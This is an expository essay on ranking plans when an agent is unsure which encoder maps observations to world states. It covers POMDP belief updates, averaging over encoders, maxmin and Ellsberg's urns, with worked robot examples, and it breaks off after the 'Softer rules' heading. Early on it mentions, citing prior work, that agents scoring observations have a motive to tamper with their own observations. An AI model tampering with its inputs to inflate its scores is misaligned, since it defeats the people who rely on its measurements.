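# Ranking plans when an agent is unsure which state encoder is correct

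## What it means to be unsure of one's own encoder

Many kinds of agents act on a world they cannot see directly. A delivery robot needs solid floor under its wheels but receives only camera images, and a doctor who hopes a patient has no tumour has to judge from a scan. An *encoder* is a function that takes such observations and returns a description of the state of the world, or a probability for each possible state.

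Much of planning theory assumes that the encoder is correct. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a standard reference on planning with imperfect senses, looks for the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". In practice, several encoders may fit everything an agent knows. They can assign different states to the same picture, and the best plan can then depend on which encoder is correct. The agent therefore needs a rule for ranking plans across encoders. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have proposed several, which can pick different plans on the same problem.

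The difficulty arises for agents whose preferences concern states of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contrasts them with agents whose utility function (the function that scores outcomes) takes observations as its input. Such an agent can score a plan without an encoder by predicting what it will observe. But it also has a motive to tamper with its own observations, an argument the paper takes from Ring and Orseau. The paper instead defines utility over the states of objects in the agent's learned model of its environment. This agent has to identify those objects from its observations, so it needs an encoder, and it can have the wrong one.

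### States, observations and the function between them

The smallest version of the problem has one observation and one decision. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture notes, writes it with four ingredients. The state *s* has a prior probability p(s). The observation *o* has a probability p(o | s) that depends on the state; this is the *observation function*. The agent sees *o* but not *s* and chooses an action *a*. It then gets a utility u(s, a), which depends on the state and the action and does not depend on the observation. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the observation function into a probability for each state:

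p(s | o) = p(s) p(o | s) / Σ p(s′) p(o | s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The map from *o* to p(s | o) is an encoder. Simeone shows that an agent which maximizes expected utility needs nothing else from the observation: its best action is the one with the highest Σ p(s | o) u(s, a).

Suppose a robot's camera shows a dark patch on the ground with a sharp edge. One dark patch in five is a hole and the rest are shadows. On an overcast day, 90% of holes and 5% of shadows have sharp edges, so the probability of a hole is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.82. Under a low sun, 90% of both holes and shadows have sharp edges, so the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.20, the same as the prior. The encoder differs between the two cases only because the observation function does, since the picture and the prior are identical.

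An observation function can also be derived from an encoder. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) consider a car at a junction that must tell from camera images whether a traffic light is green. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible image of a green light. It is much easier to train an image classifier that returns a probability for each colour, and such a classifier is an encoder. Bayes' rule then gives the observation function as p(o | s) = p(s | o) p(o) / p(s). The planner doesn't need to know p(o), because it cancels when the planner computes its probabilities. Once the prior p(s) is settled, being unsure of the observation function is therefore equivalent to being unsure of the encoder.

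Machine-learning researchers use "encoder" a little more broadly. Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function of the whole history of observations, z_t = φ(o_t, o_{t−1}, …, o_0), because a single observation may fit two or more states. In the special case they call a block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so the latest observation is enough. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar definition in which the output is a vector of numbers. An agent that cares about holes then also needs a rule for which vectors mean "hole". De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes what goes wrong when an agent replaces its model of the world and its old utility function has no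 clear meaning in the new one. To avoid this problem, we assume that all the encoders being compared return states from one common list, and that one utility function covers the list.

### Many steps: the POMDP

Most agents observe and act repeatedly. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, with three functions that connect them. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate payoff. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to s′. The agent never sees the state. It keeps a *belief* b, a probability for every state, and after each action and observation it computes a new one:

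b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

with the sum over all old states *s*. The sum carries the old belief through the action. The factor O then weights each state by how probable it makes the observation, and the denominator scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, the only one the robot can recognize on sight. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of the other three cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. The move alone gives probabilities of about 0.07 for the first cell, 0.30 for the second, 0.33 for the goal and 0.30 for the fourth. Since the robot does not see the goal, the goal's probability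 becomes 0, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.67 gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second eastward move without seeing the goal, the fourth cell has probability 0.74.

An encoder performs this update, taking a history as its input. The agent's other component is its *plan* (a "policy" in the POMDP literature), a rule that fixes an action for every belief or history that may come up. A plan can therefore include looking again and acting on the result. A plan's *value* is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

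The belief update uses the observation function O, so an agent with the wrong O can apply Bayes' rule correctly at every step and still end up confident of the wrong state.

### Doubt about the state and doubt about the encoder

When an encoder returns "hole, 0.82", the 0.82 measures uncertainty about the state. An agent that is unsure of its encoder also doubts whether 0.82 is the right number, and nothing in the output measures that doubt.

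Experiments by Schäfers and colleagues show that an estimate of a classifier's uncertainty can miss its errors. In their junction task, scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. With clean images, a planner that relied on the classifier scored −3.57, nearly as good as the −3.32 of a planner with direct access to the colour of the light. A planner that ignored the camera scored −15.4. The researchers then added noise to the images and gave some planners an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty so that they could discount doubtful predictions. With or without the estimate, planners that used the classifier lost more performance to noise on this task than on the study's other tasks. The classifier was often highly confident in wrong predictions about noisy images, and an uncertainty estimate cannot catch such errors.

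An agent's *candidate set* is the set of encoders it treats as possibly correct. Decision theorists speak of *ambiguity* when the agent has no single probability distribution over the candidates. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) adds the condition that the agent believes one of the candidates is correct but is unsure which. The paper reserves *misspecification* for the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. Most rules for ranking plans presume that the correct model is among the decision maker's hypotheses, a presumption that *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls "often questionable".

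### Where the doubt can lie

The main forms of doubt about the encoder are an unknown observation function, an unknown feature map, and a possibly corrupted sensor.

An agent with an unknown observation function knows which states are possible and how they follow one another, but not how likely each observation is in each state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies finite lists of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations, where one model on the list is correct from start to finish. If the models also agree on how states change, and differ only in their observation functions and perhaps their rewards, the list is called a multi-observation POMDP. The motivating case is the protection of an endangered bird species, where several experts disagree about parts of the model and there is no stated preference among them. In tests on RockSample, a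 benchmark in which a rover collects rocks on a grid, an agent that planned for one model when another was correct did far worse, in the worst case, than an agent with a single plan made for the whole list. An agent that has probabilities for the possible observation functions can use the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, described in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which takes those probabilities as a prior and updates them from the agent's history.

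An agent that is unsure of its encoder has several ready-made functions, or maps, from histories to states, but no account of how the states produce the observations. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the example of a video of a board game, with several maps that are each meant to extract the position on the board. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013) assume that at least one map is correct, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. They assume nothing about the other maps. They point out that the agent therefore cannot use a classical statistical test to find out which map is correct, because such a test needs a definite alternative hypothesis. Their algorithm does not need to know which map is correct, and keeps using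 a map for as long as the agent earns good rewards with it.

That method works because the agent sees its rewards. An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can't check its encoder that way, because it needs an encoder to judge how well it has done, and it is unsure which encoder is correct.

In the third form, the agent has an encoder that works under normal conditions, but something may have altered the input. Snow may cover the traffic light, or someone may have stuck tape on the lens. Simeone models this with a nominal observation function p₀(o | s) and a set of alternatives that lie within distance *r* of it for every state. The candidate set is then a continuous range instead of a short list, and its size depends on *r*, which somebody has to choose. Mathematically, a corrupted sensor is just a sensor with a different observation function, but it is a separate case because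 the corruption can come and go, and a person may be causing it on purpose.

### Example A: a dark patch

All three forms lead to the same kind of table, with one row per plan and one column per candidate encoder. Each entry is the plan's *value under that encoder*, which is its expected utility assuming that encoder is correct.

A delivery robot sees a dark patch on its path. Encoder 1 maps the image to "shadow", and encoder 2 maps it to "hole". According to *iWatchRoad* (2025), a project on mapping road damage, real pothole detectors trained on too few pictures of undamaged road tend to classify shadows as potholes because both are dark. The robot can drive straight across, lay a plank and drive over that, take a detour, or wait for help. The scores for these four plans are invented, and higher is better.

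| Plan | Value under encoder 1 (shadow) | Value under encoder 2 (hole) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 0 |
| Plank | 6 | 3 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 |

If the patch is a shadow, crossing is harmless and using the plank wastes time. If it is a hole, crossing ends the delivery, and the plank may slip. The detour and the wait cause the same delay in either case.

A robot with only one of the encoders could rank all four plans from that encoder's column. From best to worst, the order is Cross, Plank, Detour, Wait under encoder 1 and Detour, Wait, Plank, Cross under encoder 2. The best plan under encoder 1 is therefore the worst under encoder 2. Detour ranks above Wait under both encoders, but the other five pairs of plans reverse their order.

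The encoders in this example return a state with certainty, so each column lists the utilities in that state. If an encoder returns probabilities instead, each cell holds the average utility across states, weighted by their probabilities. Under the overcast-day encoder from earlier, crossing is worth 0.18 × 10, or about 1.8, which is worse than the detour's 5. Under the low-sun encoder, crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is better than the detour. The two encoders therefore rank the plans differently, even though neither returns a state with certainty.

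Rules that add or compare values across encoders are sound only if the encoders' columns share a scale. Bovy and colleagues warn that when experts supply their own reward functions, an expert who happens to use large numbers can distort the choice of plan. In example A, both columns use the same utility function over states, so a 5 under encoder 1 is worth as much as a 5 under encoder 2.

### Example B: a sensor that may be inverted

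The agent can sometimes find out which encoder is wrong by collecting more observations, but in Example B it cannot.

A robot encounters a long series of patches, each independently a hole or a shadow with equal probability. A sensor prints "hole" or "shadow" for each patch. The sensor is either faithful, and always prints the correct label, or inverted, and always prints the wrong one.

| Patch | Probability | Reading if the sensor is faithful | Reading if the sensor is inverted |
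|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 1/2 | "hole" | "shadow" |
| Shadow | 1/2 | "shadow" | "hole" |

If the sensor is faithful, half the readings will be "hole", because half the patches are holes. If it is inverted, half the readings will again be "hole", because half the patches are shadows. Any particular sequence of *n* readings has probability 1/2ⁿ under both hypotheses. An agent that starts with probability *q* that the sensor is faithful therefore ends with

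q × 1/2ⁿ / (q × 1/2ⁿ + (1 − q) × 1/2ⁿ) = q

however large *n* is. Noise makes no difference. A sensor that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both print "hole" for half the patches.

The tie depends on the even odds. If the robot knew that 30% of patches were holes, a faithful sensor would print "hole" 30% of the time and an inverted one 70% of the time, so a few dozen readings would usually show which sensor it had. But the robot has to learn the 30% figure from something other than the sensor. Otherwise, "faithful, with 30% holes" and "inverted, with 70% holes" predict the same readings, so the readings can't break the tie.

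Statisticians know the general problem from *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits an observation at each step. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, explain that if two models give the same distribution over sequences of observations, no amount of data from that distribution can tell them apart. Renaming the hidden states is a trivial way to produce such a pair, an ambiguity that *Clustering risk in Non-parametric Hidden Markov and I.I.D. Models* (2023) calls label switching. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under its conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations is enough to recover the whole model, but only "up to label swapping of the hidden states". This ambiguity doesn't matter for sorting patches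 into two groups, but the robot also needs to know which group is the holes.

Suppose the robot will cross or detour depending on the next reading. We can use the utilities from example A to compute the value of each plan before that reading arrives.

| Plan | Value if the sensor is faithful | Value if the sensor is inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross on "shadow", detour on "hole" | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Cross on "hole", detour on "shadow" | 2.5 | 7.5 |
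| Always detour | 5 | 5 |

With a faithful sensor, the plan in the top row crosses a shadow half the time, scoring 10, and detours around a hole the other half, scoring 5. With an inverted sensor, it drives into a hole half the time and detours around a shadow the other half. Sensor readings alone can't help the robot tell which sensor it has, but other evidence might, such as prodding a few patches with a stick.

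### The rival rules

An agent that doesn't know which encoder is correct still has to choose a plan, and it can use one of several rules. *Averaging* assigns each encoder a probability and ranks plans by their probability-weighted value. *Maxmin* chooses the plan whose lowest value under any candidate encoder is highest. *Minimax regret* measures how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each encoder, then chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The *unanimity rule* uses every probability distribution over encoders that the agent considers admissible. It ranks one plan above another only if the first has at least as high an expected value under all of them and a higher one under some. This can leave many pairs of plans unranked.

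## Averaging over the candidate encoders

Averaging treats the question of which encoder is correct like any other unknown fact. The agent gives each candidate encoder *i* a probability q_i and gives each plan π the value

V(π) = Σ q_i V_i(π)

where V_i(π) is the plan's value under encoder *i* and the probabilities add up to one. It then ranks the plans by V.

In example A, suppose the robot has seen the dark patch and gives encoder 1 (shadow) a probability of 0.7.

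| Plan | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Plank | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 | 5.1 |
| Detour | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 | 4 |

The robot crosses, although crossing is the worst plan if the patch is a hole. If *q* is the probability that encoder 1 is correct, Cross is worth 10*q* and Detour is always worth 5, so Cross ranks above Detour only when *q* is greater than 0.5. Plank is worth 3 + 3*q* and never ranks first. Even at *q* = 0.5, where Cross and Detour tie at 5, it is worth only 4.5.

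### The case for averaging

The best-known defence of averaging derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage considered an agent that chooses between acts, where an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. His axioms require the agent to have a consistent ranking of all acts. They also include the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts lead to the same outcome whenever some event doesn't happen, that shared outcome must not affect how the agent ranks them. Savage proved that an agent that satisfies all his axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility with a single probability distribution and a single utility function.

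The argument carries over to encoders if the "state of the world" includes which encoder is correct. Suppose two plans would do equally badly if encoder 2 were correct. Under the sure-thing principle, the robot should choose between them based on how they do under encoder 1, whether the shared result under encoder 2 is a short delay or a lost parcel. Maxmin violates this principle, and the unanimity rule drops the requirement to rank every pair of plans.

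Averaging also avoids dominated choices, meaning plans that some alternative beats under every encoder. Detour beats Wait by one point under both encoders, so it beats Wait by one point in any average. No single plan beats Plank under both encoders, but a robot that crosses with probability 0.3 and detours otherwise scores 6.5 under encoder 1 and 3.5 under encoder 2, against Plank's 6 and 3. The statistician Abraham Wald proved general results of this kind in the 1940s. With a finite list of encoders and plans, if a plan is not the best for any choice of probabilities, some random mixture of the others beats it under every encoder.

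The third argument concerns learning. After an observation *o*, the agent updates the probability of each encoder by Bayes' rule:

q_i′ = q_i P(o | i) / Σ q_j P(o | j)

Suppose the wind blows a leaf onto the patch and the leaf drops out of sight. If this has probability 0.2 for a shadow and 0.8 for a hole, the probability of encoder 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. Crossing is then worth 3.7, so the robot detours. It would have made the same choice in advance, since the plan "cross unless the leaf disappears" is worth 7.5 at the start, more than the 7 for crossing regardless. The two choices agree because the average value of a conditional plan is a sum with one term for each possible observation. Choosing the best action after each observation maximizes each term, and therefore the sum.

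### The encoder as a hidden part of the state

When the agent acts over many steps, it can fold its doubt about the encoder into a single larger POMDP. Each state of the new problem is a pair (s, i) of a physical state and the index of the correct encoder. The three functions become

T′((s, i), a, (s′, j)) = T(s, a, s′) if j = i, and 0 otherwise

O′((s′, i), a, o) = O_i(s′, a, o)

R′((s, i), a) = R(s, a)

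The physical state changes as before, while the index stays fixed. The index determines which observation function produces the readings but doesn't affect the reward. If all the encoders share the same prior b over states, the starting belief gives each pair of state s and encoder i the probability q_i b(s). The ordinary belief update then tracks the state and the encoder together, and any method for solving POMDPs will find the plan with the highest average value. With *n* physical states and *k* encoders, the new problem has n × k states.

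The robot from the previous section, which saw a dark patch with a sharp edge, shows how the update works. One patch in five is a hole. The robot doesn't know whether the overcast or the low-sun observation function applies, so it gives each a probability of one half.

| State and encoder | Probability before | Probability of a sharp edge | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole, overcast | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
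| Shadow, overcast | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Hole, low sun | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Shadow, low sun | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The probability of a hole is now 0.32. This is the average of the two encoders' outputs, 0.82 and 0.20, weighted by the encoders' updated probabilities, because the picture is also evidence about which encoder is correct. Sharp edges are much more common under a low sun, so the probability of the overcast encoder has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging with the original weights would wrongly give 0.51 and change the robot's choice. With the utilities from example A, crossing has an expected utility of 6.8 at a probability of 0.32 and 4.9 at 0.51, against 5 for the detour.

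This is a problem for agents whose encoders are trained classifiers. A planner with one classifier doesn't need p(o), the overall probability of the picture, but the update over several classifiers needs a p(o) for each, because that is the P(o | i) in Bayes' rule. The classifiers don't provide it, so the agent has to get it from another source.

### Learning an observation function

An agent may know the possible states without having a short list of candidate observation functions. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) introduced a model for such agents, and *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) worked out its theory. The agent represents what it knows about the observation function as counts of how often each observation has followed each state and action. The estimated probability of an observation is its count divided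 by the total for that state and action. The starting counts express the prior, and large starting counts express confidence because new data then shift the estimate less. A second set of counts can represent an unknown transition function in the same way.

Because the agent never sees the state, it can't be sure which count to raise. The counts are therefore hidden variables too, and the agent keeps a belief over combinations of state and counts. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before it opens one. The sensor is right 85% of the time, but the agent starts with counts of five correct readings and three wrong ones for each door, an expected accuracy of 62.5%. When it hears the tiger on the left, it keeps track of two possibilities. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.625, in which case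 the count of correct readings for that door rises to six, or on the right with probability 0.375, in which case the count of wrong readings for that door rises to four. In the simulations, the agent's estimate of the sensor and its returns both improved over 100 episodes.

The starting counts matter here because they already favour a sensor that is right more often than wrong. If the agent had started with four correct and four wrong readings for each door, it could never have learned from listening alone which door a "left" reading indicated. The robot with the possibly inverted sensor has the same problem.

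The same study tested RockSample, the benchmark in which a rover checks and collects rocks. The rover had to learn how its sensor's accuracy falls with distance. It began with four equally likely candidate accuracy profiles, drawn at random between 45% and 95%. It also assumed the sensor's error rate was the same for good and bad rocks. After about 50 episodes, it earned as much reward as a rover that knew the true sensor accuracy.

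Exact computation soon becomes impossible because every possible sequence of states produces its own counts. Ross and colleagues can bound the number of combinations in the belief at step *t* only by |S|^(t+1), where |S| is the number of physical states. With two states, that limit passes two billion by step 30. Their planner keeps only a few combinations, such as the 16 most probable, and looks a few steps ahead. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) reduces the computation further by simulating possible futures. Each simulation draws one state and one set of counts from the belief, and the search spends most of its time on promising actions. This method handled problems that earlier methods could not. A finite list of encoders takes much less computation to track because its belief never needs more than n × k numbers, though planning can still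 require a lot of computation.

### Choosing an encoder by the reward it earns

Another line of research assigns no probabilities to the encoders and instead chooses among them using the rewards the agent receives. Maillard and colleagues' Best Lower Bound algorithm chooses among maps from histories to states. It works in stages, each twice as long as the last. In a stage of τ steps, the agent explores for the first τ^(2/3) steps, divided equally among the maps. With each map, it runs a standard learning algorithm as though that map were correct and records the average reward. It then subtracts a margin of error from each average to get a lower bound and continues with the map whose bound is highest. If the rewards later fall below that bound, the agent drops the map for the rest of the stage and tries the next one.

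The researchers measure performance by *regret*, the reward an agent would have earned by knowing the correct map and the best policy for it, minus what the agent actually earned. The regret of Best Lower Bound after *T* steps is of order T^(2/3), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The exponent comes from balancing two sources of regret. In a stage of τ steps, exploration adds up to τ^(2/3). It also leaves an error of about τ^(−1/3) in the estimate of each map's average reward, which adds about τ^(2/3) over the stage. More exploration would reduce this error but increase the regret from exploring.

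*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* claimed to improve the regret bound from order T^(2/3) to order √T. After a million steps, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000, leaving aside constants and logarithms. But the proof relied on an earlier result that contained a mistake. Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues (2019) report the mistake in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* and prove a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a new algorithm called UCB-MS. For each map, UCB-MS computes the highest average reward still consistent with the data, and it uses the map with the highest value. It eliminates a map once the rewards fall further below that value than they plausibly would if the map were correct.

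Either algorithm can keep using a wrong map forever if that map earns as much reward as the correct one would. This does no harm to an agent that cares only about reward. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) also uses a standard based only on reward, calling a learning algorithm "well-specified" if its regret stays within its promised bound.

An agent whose utility depends on unobserved states has no such rewards to test against. If it scores itself with the encoder it is using, any encoder can pass the test. In example B, a robot that trusts the sensor crosses when it reads "shadow", while a robot that believes the sensor is inverted crosses when it reads "hole". Both credit themselves with an average of 7.5, even though one of them is driving into holes.

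Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a related result for agents that choose among abstractions, which are functions that group states together. If an agent scores each abstraction by how well it predicts its own labels, an abstraction that groups states with different best actions can score very well on its coarse labels, and the data it leads the agent to collect never refute it. The agent's regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The remedy they describe is to score all the abstractions against one shared target, the expected future reward. But their agents estimate rewards from the ones they have received, so an agent that receives no rewards can't use this remedy.

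The agent can average without observing rewards, because it can compute expected utility from its belief about the state, but unobserved rewards can still make learning fail. Ross and colleagues warn that if the transition and observation functions are both unknown, the rewards are unobserved and the prior is uninformative, the agent may settle on a wrong model. That model can predict every observation correctly and still predict the rewards badly. The agent avoids this problem if it observes its rewards and uses them in its updates.

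### Objections to the prior

In example A, a robot that gives encoder 1 a probability of 0.55 crosses, and a robot that gives it 0.45 takes the detour. Critics object that nothing in the robot's evidence may justify one number over the other. Equal probabilities aren't a neutral default, because they depend on how someone listed the encoders. If the list included two slightly different versions of encoder 1 that both return "shadow", equal probabilities would give "shadow" a total of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

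Defenders have two replies. The first is that data can overwhelm the prior. In the RockSample tests, Ross and colleagues gave some rovers a prior that was far too optimistic, equivalent to having seen 16 correct readings and one error. Those rovers made serious mistakes early on but earned close to the best possible reward after about 80 episodes. This reply fails in example B, where the readings never favour either encoder, so the prior decides the matter permanently.

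The other reply is that the robot can't avoid taking a position. If it crosses, it acts as if the probability of encoder 1 were at least 0.5, and if it detours, as if that probability were at most 0.5. It doesn't need a precise number, only to know whether the probability is above or below 0.5. This is a good reply for an agent that has to act immediately. It is weaker as an argument about how the agent should *rank* plans, because it relies on Savage's requirement that the agent rank every pair of plans, and a critic with no evidence either way would reject that requirement.

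### When no candidate is correct

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so an agent never discovers an encoder that it left off its list. Its belief shifts towards the candidates that best predict its observations, which may not be the ones that lead to the best plans. For example, a candidate might predict the texture of ordinary road accurately but fail to distinguish holes from shadows.

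Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, quantify the loss that an approximate map can cause for agents that choose among maps. A map has error ε if, roughly, it groups together only histories whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by less than about ε. The loss also depends on the *diameter* D, the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. They construct problems in which the best average reward under the approximate map differs from the true one by more than εD/56 per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. With an error of 0.01 and a diameter of 100, that is about 0.018 per step. The best plan under such a map can lose a similar amount, and more data do not remove this loss because it recurs at every step.

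The natural response is to enlarge the candidate set. The Bayes-adaptive model can cover every observation function for a given list of states, and Ross and colleagues say the main concern is that the prior gives the correct model some weight. They also discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment, but no computer can compute it exactly. An agent might instead reserve some probability for "none of these". It would then need a value for each plan under an unspecified encoder, and somebody would have to make those values up.

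### Encoders with different state spaces

So far, every encoder has returned states from one list, with one utility function for the whole list. Suppose instead that encoder 1 returns "hole" or "shadow", while encoder 2 returns the depth of the ground in centimetres, and each comes with its own utility function. Multiplying one of these functions by a positive number doesn't change which plan scores highest under it, so the preferences under each encoder alone don't determine how large its units should be, even though the average depends on those units.

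If we multiply the encoder 2 column of example A by *c*, Detour's average becomes 3.5 + 1.5c, while Cross's stays at 7. Cross stays ahead if we double the column, but Detour moves ahead if we triple it. Adding a constant to the column does not change the ranking, because it raises every plan's average by the same amount. For a general probability *q* of encoder 1, the robot prefers Cross to Detour exactly when q / (1 − q) is greater than *c*. Changing the units therefore has the same effect as changing the odds of the two encoders, so a carefully chosen prior does not help an agent that has no common scale.

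One proposed solution is to rescale every column so that its worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. In example A, this moves the flip between Cross and Detour from 0.5 to about 0.55. But the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add a plan to cross at full speed, worth 9 if the patch is a shadow and −40 if it is a hole. The robot would never choose this plan, because it is worse than Cross under both encoders. But adding it widens the range of the encoder 2 column so much that the other four plans all score close to 1 there, which moves the flip to about 0.12. A robot with a probability of 0.3 for encoder 1 would then switch from detouring to crossing.

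The algorithms that select maps by reward avoid this problem. Their maps can have completely different state spaces, because the agent compares them all by the reward it receives. An agent that cares about states needs another common measure, such as a translation of each state space into one list of outcomes that its utility function covers. The agent can be as unsure of that translation as it is of the encoders.

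## Choosing the plan with the best worst case

Averaging needs a probability for every encoder, but people often make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave the standard examples. In the simpler one, each of two urns holds 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on a draw from urn A. If they prefer red from A to red from B, and black from A to black from B, they seem to think that red and black each have a probability below one half in urn B. No probabilities fit these choices, because the two have to add up to one.

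The other example tests Savage's sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets give the same result if the ball is yellow, so under the principle that result should not affect which bet people prefer. Ellsberg gave such choices to leading decision theorists, and Savage was among those who persisted in breaking the axioms. In Ellsberg's account, such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, but they don't expect the worst.

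These choices are evidence about people, and a robot need not copy them. They matter for ranking plans if reasonable axioms permit them.

### The axioms behind maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler found such axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. Four of their six axioms are common in decision theory: the agent ranks every pair of plans consistently, its ranking has no sudden jumps, it never ranks a plan below one that does no better in any state, and it prefers some plan to another. The other two concern mixtures, which follow one plan with some probability and another otherwise. A mixture's value under each encoder is therefore a weighted average of the two plans' values under that encoder.

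*Certainty independence* applies to mixtures with constant plans, which are worth the same under every encoder, as Detour is in example A. If the agent prefers plan f to plan g, mixing each with the same constant plan in the same proportions must not change that preference. The standard independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any plan. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it ranks any mixture of them at least as high as either.

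Example B, where the sensor may be inverted, shows why the weaker axiom matters. Trusting the sensor is worth 7.5 if it is faithful and 2.5 if it is inverted, and reading it backwards has the opposite values. Suppose the robot is indifferent between these plans. Tossing a fair coin to choose one has an expected value of 5 under either encoder, so uncertainty aversion allows the robot to prefer the toss as a hedge. Standard independence rules this preference out. It requires the robot to remain indifferent when each plan is mixed half and half with reading the sensor backwards. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just reading the sensor backwards, so the robot can't prefer the toss. Mixing a plan with Detour provides no such hedge, because it moves every value the same fraction of the way towards 5.

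Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when some utility function and some *credal set* C, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, reproduce it. Applied to encoders, the value of a plan π is

V(π) = min Σ q_i V_i(π)

where the minimum runs over all distributions q in C. The ranking determines C uniquely. If C holds a single distribution, the rule is averaging. If C holds every distribution over the encoders, the minimum always falls on a distribution that gives one encoder a probability of 1, so V(π) is the plan's lowest value under any encoder.

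The rule explains the preference for urn A. A bet on urn A wins with probability 0.5 under every distribution in the set, while a bet on either colour from urn B can have a lower minimum probability of winning. Comparing only the worst outcomes would not distinguish the urns, because every bet can lose.

The theorem doesn't specify which credal set C an agent should use. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that C can represent either beliefs too vague for a single prior or the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under the second interpretation, the axioms support the minimax rule that Wald recommended to experimenters who have no prior.

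### What the rule guarantees

If the correct encoder is in the candidate set, a plan's true value can't be less than its minimum value over the set. Maxmin chooses the plan with the highest minimum. In example A, the minimums are 0 for Cross, 3 for Plank, 5 for Detour and 4 for Wait, so the robot takes the detour. No lottery over the four plans has a higher minimum, because no plan scores more than 5 if the patch is a hole. A robot that maximizes average value, with a probability of 0.7 for "shadow", chooses Cross, which has an average of 7 but a minimum of 0.

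The guarantee does not require probabilities over encoders, and it applies to a single decision as well as to a long series. But it covers only expected utility, so a delivery can still fail through bad luck, and it does not hold if the correct encoder is missing from the set.

When the agent can randomize, it should include lotteries among its options. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The maxmin choice is a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. The bet with the next-best worst case pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. Yet no probability of heads gives the 2.35 bet the highest expected payoff of the six. The agent can do better with a lottery that selects the second bet with probability 0.8 and otherwise selects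 a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. The lottery's expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. An agent unsure of its encoder can hedge in the same way, provided that nobody who controls the sensor can see the result of the lottery.

### Softer rules

Several other rules give the worst case less weight or measure it differently. The table applies four rules to example A. The average and the smooth value use probabilities of 0.7 for "shadow" and 0.3 for "hole".

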